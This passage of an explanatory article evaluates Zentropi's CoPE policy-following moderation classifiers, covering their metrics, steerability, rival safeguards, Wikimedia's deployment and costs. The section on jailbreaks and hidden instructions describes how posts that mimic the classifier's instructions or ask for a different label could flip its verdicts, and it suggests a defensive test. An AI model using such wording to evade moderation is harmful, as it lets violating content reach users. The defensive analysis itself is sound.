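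Precision also depends on how common violations are, and Zentropi doesn't report what share of its test posts were violations. Suppose a test has 30 violating posts and 90 harmless ones, and a model catches 27 of the violating posts and wrongly flags 9 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 0.75. On a platform where 100 of every 10,000 posts break the rule, the same error rates would give 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, a precision of 0.08. Real traffic is mostly easier to classify than a moderation test, so the drop would probably be smaller, but an operator should not expect the precision reported on the model card.

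Zentropi's published scores all use the model's default answer. A platform with few reviewers would choose a higher cut-off for flagging content, which could change how the models rank. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched Iris Content Guard's F1 on users' requests (88.5% against 88.8%). But when each could flag at most 5% of harmless requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and Iris Content Guard caught 78.6%. Models that reason before answering tend to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the cut-off. CoPE may do better because it does not reason first, but Zentropi has published no results at other cut-offs.

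### Measuring steerability

None of these scores directly measures steerability, the property that Zentropi calls the main improvement in CoPE-B. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a model can score well on a benchmark because its built-in judgment happens to agree with the test's rules, then fail when a platform's rules differ from that judgment. Zentropi's card for the multimodal model describes an evaluation based on seven public reference policies. If the 2026 test used only one policy per harm area, it never tested the same post under different policies.

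Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that steerability had no well-defined metric, and since then other researchers have proposed several. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, use the simplest:

steerability = posts whose label changes when the policy changes ÷ all posts

A model that changed its labels at random would score well on this measure, so they also checked the answers against human labels under each policy. They tested 13 models as judges of safety, including three specialized for the task, and found that the models broadly kept applying their own standards of what is unsafe. This supports Zentropi's view that ordinary models do not reliably follow a policy, but it is not evidence that CoPE does.

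*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses a stricter measure. It pairs policies that require opposite answers for the same image, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. The same method would work for text. In the earlier example, a post's correct labels under five policies are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives six such pairs. A model that ignores the policy gets none of these pairs right. A model that answers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 gets four labels right but only three pairs. Zentropi could easily calculate such a score, because its contradictory training examples are already in this form.

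Longer policies are also harder to apply, because exceptions and conditions can change what another rule requires. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations with policies of about 20 rules each, asking for the exact set of rules broken. GPT-5.5, the best of them, got this right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when they interacted, and 12.9% when the policies used invented concepts, so that prior knowledge was no help. The scoring is strict, since a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 54% of the time. *SafePyramid* also includes a version that asks about one rule at a time, which would suit CoPE's one-digit answers.

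OpenAI likewise counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy in the prompt right. By that measure, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports 43.6% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, against 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking and 32.1% for gpt-oss-20b, the model without safeguard training. In Zentropi's test, the same two small models are only 0.03 apart in average F1. OpenAI's test also favors its own models, but the contrast suggests average F1 can hide real differences in how well models follow policies.

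Such a measure would be especially useful for CoPE-B-S1 because it can apply several policies at once. Zentropi does not appear to have published accuracy scores for that model. In May 2026 it also promised a separate steerability benchmark comparing models directly, but it does not seem to have released that either.

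## How CoPE compares with other safeguards and performs in use

Safeguard classifiers differ in accuracy, in how much they let a platform use its own rules, and in whether they give a reason for their answer. The table compares CoPE-B-A4B with three other open-weight models.

| Model | Rules it applies | What it returns | Parameters | Accepts images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Built-in harm categories, partly adjustable in the prompt | Safe or unsafe, plus the category | 12 billion | Yes |
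| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | The operator's policy | Written reasoning, then a verdict | 21 billion (3.6 billion active) | No |
| Shieldstral | The operator's policy | A score | 3 billion | Yes |
| CoPE-B-A4B | The operator's policy | 1 or 0, with a probability | 25.2 billion (3.8 billion active) | No |

Meta intended Llama Guard mainly for screening the prompts and answers of AI chatbots. An operator can describe a category or add examples in the prompt, but Chakrabarti and colleagues do not count Llama Guard 4 among the models designed to take a policy as input. Zentropi has since published the steerability benchmark it promised in May 2026, and the results support this distinction. *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (Zentropi, 2026) lists scores of 0.045 for Llama Guard 4, 0.766 for CoPE-B-S1 and 0.777 for GPT-5.4. Zentropi ran the test itself, but its choice of policies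 is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy, as CoPE does, but writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

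Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, is the closest to CoPE in design. *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that the model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the content violates the policy, and that the strength of each possible answer is used to produce a continuous score. CoPE is therefore no longer unique in taking a written policy and returning a score. Shieldstral is also much smaller than CoPE-B-A4B and handles images, which Zentropi supports only in its proprietary model. If CoPE has an advantage over Shieldstral, the most likely source is its training on contradictory examples.

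### Speed or reasons

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write its output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each. CoPE writes one token, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote about 100 in reply to requests of about 200 tokens and took about a second, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

The extra tokens provide an explanation that moderators can check against the policy and platforms can use when a user appeals. In a later Wikimedia test, the explanation for a spam message was that it urged people to click for money and contained a suspicious link. Such explanations may omit what determined the decision, but CoPE doesn't provide any explanation. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they hoped to add explanations by including them in the training data. CoPE-B-A4B, released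 five months later, still outputs only one digit.

ROOST suggests using a fast classifier to check every post and a slower reasoning model for the harder cases. If the fast model takes 0.05 seconds per post, the slow one takes 0.5 seconds, and 5% of posts go on to the slow one, the average is 0.075 seconds per post, and the harder cases still get a written explanation. Anthropic researchers have found the same arrangement useful for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get an AI model to break its rules. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that classifiers that need very little compute work well as a first stage.

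The weakness is that the second model never receives a violation that the first one confidently passes. If each stage catches 95% of the violations it is given, the pair catches only about 90%. The first stage therefore needs a low cut-off, and its scores have to be informative enough to pick out the hard cases.

ROOST's Coop software can route posts to human reviewers based on their CoPE scores. The built-in integration uses the older CoPE-A-9B. ROOST lists a Zentropi account with API access as a requirement, so a platform that runs Coop on its own servers would still send its posts to Zentropi for labeling.

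### CoPE at Wikimedia

Wikimedia has published the most detailed outside account of running CoPE. It wanted to reduce the abuse and noise entering its wikis and give moderators clearer signals about what remained. After trying gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, its engineers turned to CoPE-A-9B in early 2026.

The first obstacle was memory. CoPE-A-9B's weights took up 17.27 GiB on a GPU, the type of processor that runs such models. The engineers believed that LiftWing, Wikimedia's service for hosting machine-learning models, gave each model only 16 GB. They spent about eight hours compressing the weights to 9.65 GB, then found that their software could not run the compressed version on the test GPU. But LiftWing's production GPUs actually had 24 GB partitions, so the original model fitted.

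Wikimedia's *Deploy CoPE-A on LiftWing* also describes a more serious problem, in which the server froze without crashing or logging an error when engineers tried real policies of close to 8,000 tokens. The model had handled requests of under 500 tokens. The engineers stopped the freezing by capping the input at 4,096 tokens, half the model's stated limit, without having found the cause. One engineer had also questioned whether the model was worth pursuing, since it gave only yes-or-no answers while gpt-oss-safeguard gave reasons.

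Deploying CoPE-B-A4B went more smoothly. Wikimedia first ran it with general-purpose software, and one request took 161 milliseconds. After the engineers moved it to vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly, similar requests took 42 to 47 milliseconds. They then sent it 3,830 requests using the policies of the team that would be its main user, and none failed. The model handled about 32 requests a second. The median response time was 36 milliseconds, 95% of responses arrived within 100 milliseconds, and the slowest took about 1.6 seconds. The model went into production on LiftWing some time after 16 June 2026, the date of the last server log.

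Wikimedia's *Deploy gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on LiftWing* reports much slower results for that model, which handled 13.6 to 16.6 requests a second in load tests, with median response times of 2.8 to 4.0 seconds. The two servers were under very different loads, so the roughly 100-fold speed advantage these figures suggest for CoPE is not a like-for-like comparison. The average number of requests in progress equals the number completed per second multiplied by the average time each one takes. For CoPE that is 32 × 0.048, or about 1.5. For gpt-oss-safeguard it is about 50, using the median as a rough average. Processing that many requests at once slows each of them, while CoPE's server rarely had more than a few in progress. The CoPE test may also have stopped well short of the most its server could handle.

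Single requests give a fairer comparison. In production, gpt-oss-safeguard took 0.515 seconds to judge a spam message and explain its answer. CoPE-B-A4B took 0.046 seconds on almost the same message, though with a much shorter policy. CoPE-B-A4B is plausibly around ten times faster on short requests, and the gap would grow if gpt-oss-safeguard generated longer reasoning.

The task pages contain no accuracy results. They show CoPE-B-A4B's answers to three test messages under a one-sentence spam policy, and all three labels are reasonable. However, the model put the probability of a violation below 0.00001 for a message that people could reasonably disagree about, which invited readers to a blog of app reviews through a link in the author's bio. If the model is this certain about most borderline posts, a platform that sends only posts with intermediate probabilities to a second model will miss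 many of the hard cases. Three messages are too few to show whether it is. One Wikimedia employee asked to keep the plain label for now, "until we have more confidence in the confidence scores".

Only tools inside Wikimedia's network can call the production version of CoPE, and the team had been using the earlier test version to refine its policies. Production use does not by itself mean that CoPE is removing edits.

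### Zentropi's speed and hardware claims

Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE-A-9B answers in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a GPU made for data centers. A Zentropi blog post, reproduced on webfan.website, gives the same speed for "a single consumer GPU". The paper's example of a consumer GPU, the NVIDIA L40S, is also a data-center product. The model fits on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, but by Wikimedia's measurement it is too large for a 16 GB card unless the operator compresses the weights. Chakrabarti and colleagues also put the limit for real-time filtering at 100 milliseconds, which a response time of "under 200" may not meet. In Wikimedia's test, CoPE-B-A4B met that limit for 95% of requests.

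CoPE-B-A4B needs much more memory. Zentropi puts its weights at about 52 GB and recommends one 80 GB GPU. It also advertises "consumer-GPU inference cost", which can only refer to computation per token, since the weights are too large for ordinary consumer cards. The saving is greatest when the model handles one request at a time, because tokens from simultaneous requests use different experts and the GPU has to read more of the model's parameters. Wikimedia's GPU had far more memory than the recommended minimum, with 123 GiB still free after loading the weights. Its engineers capped the input at 16,384 tokens, so their results provide little evidence of how the model handles policies near the advertised limit of 256,000 tokens.

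gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is slower than CoPE but easier to fit on a small machine, because OpenAI releases it in a compressed format. It took up 14.3 GiB in Wikimedia's first test. Zentropi plans compressed versions of CoPE-B.

Platforms without suitable hardware can pay for hosting. Zentropi and its partner Parasail are giving away two trillion tokens of CoPE-B-S1, after which the price is $0.010 per million. At that rate, checking a billion posts at 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, compared with $5 million for GPT-5.4.

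### Checking a chatbot's prompts and answers

CoPE can check both what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. To check a prompt, the operator puts it in the content field and blocks or redirects the request if CoPE returns 1. The policy can be narrow, like Willner's policy on altering photos of real people, which covers style transfer and requests that combine clothing changes with body changes, but not requests for a new image of a fictional character.

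Checking prompts alone is not enough. In another post on webfan.website, Zentropi notes that users find creative ways to phrase requests and that an innocent prompt sometimes produces an unacceptable image. Checking the output too catches some of these cases. But a chatbot shows its answer as it writes, so a classifier that waits for the complete text may flag a violation only after the user has read it.

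Zentropi's streaming probe, an experimental add-on for CoPE-A-9B from March 2026, tries to give an earlier warning. For each token of the chatbot's answer, CoPE computes a hidden state, an internal list of 3,584 numbers. The policy comes before the content in the prompt, so each hidden state can reflect both the policy and everything the chatbot has written so far. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state *x* into a score:

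*s* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *w* holds one learned weight for each of the 3,584 numbers (which the probe first puts on a common scale), and *b* is a constant. The probe adds almost no computation to running CoPE.

The training labels matter more than the formula. Zentropi marked where each violation begins, labeling earlier tokens 0 and later ones 1, and labeled all tokens in harmless examples 0. If every token in a violating text were labeled 1, the probe would learn to flag a violation at the first word. The examples totaled about 224,000 tokens, according to Zentropi's *CoPE Streaming Probe*.

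Scores for single tokens jump around, so Zentropi recommends a moving average that gives the newest score a weight of about 0.3:

new average = 0.3 × new score + 0.7 × previous average

In Zentropi's demonstration with the 64-token rant about a coworker, the running average first passes 0.5 at token 32. The previous average is 0.417 and the new score is 0.745, so this formula, which gives the new score a weight of 0.3, produces 0.515. Zentropi reports 0.532, and its figures match a weight of 0.35. Recalculating the whole series with 0.3 still gives a crossing at token 32, but barely, at about 0.502.

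The example also shows how much the result depends on the cut-off. The first clear insult is complete by token 17, so the alarm comes 15 tokens late. The average then falls below 0.5 at the next token and never rises above 0.537. With a cut-off of 0.55, the probe would have missed the rant, although CoPE's final score for it was 1.000. Zentropi advises operators to set a separate cut-off for each policy and to treat the probe as an early warning. It reports an F1 of 0.859 at the end of the text, where the probe does about as well as CoPE. It doesn't report how often the probe misses violations or raises false alarms partway through, when the probe would be useful.

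Running CoPE alongside the chatbot also means paying to run a second model. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) proposes a cheaper probe that uses hidden states the chatbot already computes. But the chatbot's prompt does not normally include the operator's moderation policy, so such a probe would probably need retraining when the policy changes. CoPE's probe costs more to run but takes the policy as input.

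AI agents take actions such as sending email or running code. They are harder to check because a step that looks harmless on its own may be dangerous given the steps before it. Zentropi warned in May that CoPE-B-A4B was "not yet optimized for agentic patterns". In November it suggested using CoPE-B-S1 to check an agent's tool calls against a policy before they run, but it does not appear to have published accuracy figures for that use.

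### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

CoPE can flag a harmful request or the harmful answer that follows a successful jailbreak, but it is unknown whether it still does so when someone tries to fool CoPE itself. Neither the 2025 paper nor Zentropi's card for CoPE-B-A4B reports a test against adversarial wording or instructions hidden in the content, and there seem to be no outside tests of either. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research that found moderation models overconfident and often unreliable on adversarial inputs.

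CoPE may be vulnerable to posts containing text that looks like part of its instructions, because only plain-text headings separate the policy from the post in the prompt. Contradictory training teaches the model to follow the policy closely, but Zentropi does not mention training examples in which the post contains competing instructions. Open weights also let an attacker test different wordings in private. But the model outputs only a digit, so a successful attack can change a label but cannot extract text or trigger an action directly.

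An operator can measure part of this risk before relying on CoPE. The operator can take posts that the model flags correctly, disguise the wording or add a sentence asking for a different label, and count how many labels change. Checking the chatbot's answers is a partial backup, because someone who disguises a request does not fully control how the chatbot words its reply.

### Language, fairness and censorship

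CoPE-A-9B was trained and tested only in English. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that organizations working in other languages must therefore choose between an unvalidated system and less effective tools. This is a serious limitation for Wikimedia, which has wikis in hundreds of languages. Its engineers ran into a similar problem with gpt-oss-safeguard when they found that OpenAI's multilingual tests had not covered classification under a supplied policy. They concluded that they might have to build their own benchmark from real Wikipedia policies in each language, and CoPE would need the same work.

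Fairness testing is also incomplete. The 2025 paper reports no systematic audit across demographic groups, and in May 2026 Zentropi said its bias evaluation was "still ongoing" and asked users to monitor results themselves. A useful audit would compare how often CoPE wrongly flags harmless posts in different dialects or about different groups. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that contradictory training may reduce some bias by discouraging the model from relying on cultural assumptions, but they have not tested this. They also cite a finding that classifiers with similar accuracy can label the same post differently because of minor training choices. Switching to a new generation of CoPE could therefore change whose posts a platform removes, even if the model's F1 score stays the same.

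A model that follows any policy will also follow a repressive one. A government could define criticism of its leaders as a violation and apply the rule to every post, and CoPE's low cost would make this easier. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a Freedom House report that found that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning against disfavored political, social or religious speech. But they argue that such a model also lets small communities enforce their own standards without adopting those of a large platform.

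They proposed an OpenRAIL license as a safeguard. It would ban surveillance, require anyone who passes the model on to keep the restrictions, and let the developer restrict the model after a violation. They admitted it would be hard to enforce and expected it to help mainly where courts are effective. Zentropi gave up even that protection when it released CoPE-B-A4B under Apache 2.0. This probably matters little in practice, since a determined censor would ignore the license and gpt-oss-safeguard is also available under Apache 2.0. But if a company uses the newer model for surveillance, Zentropi no longer has a legal claim against it, even in a country where such a claim might have succeeded.
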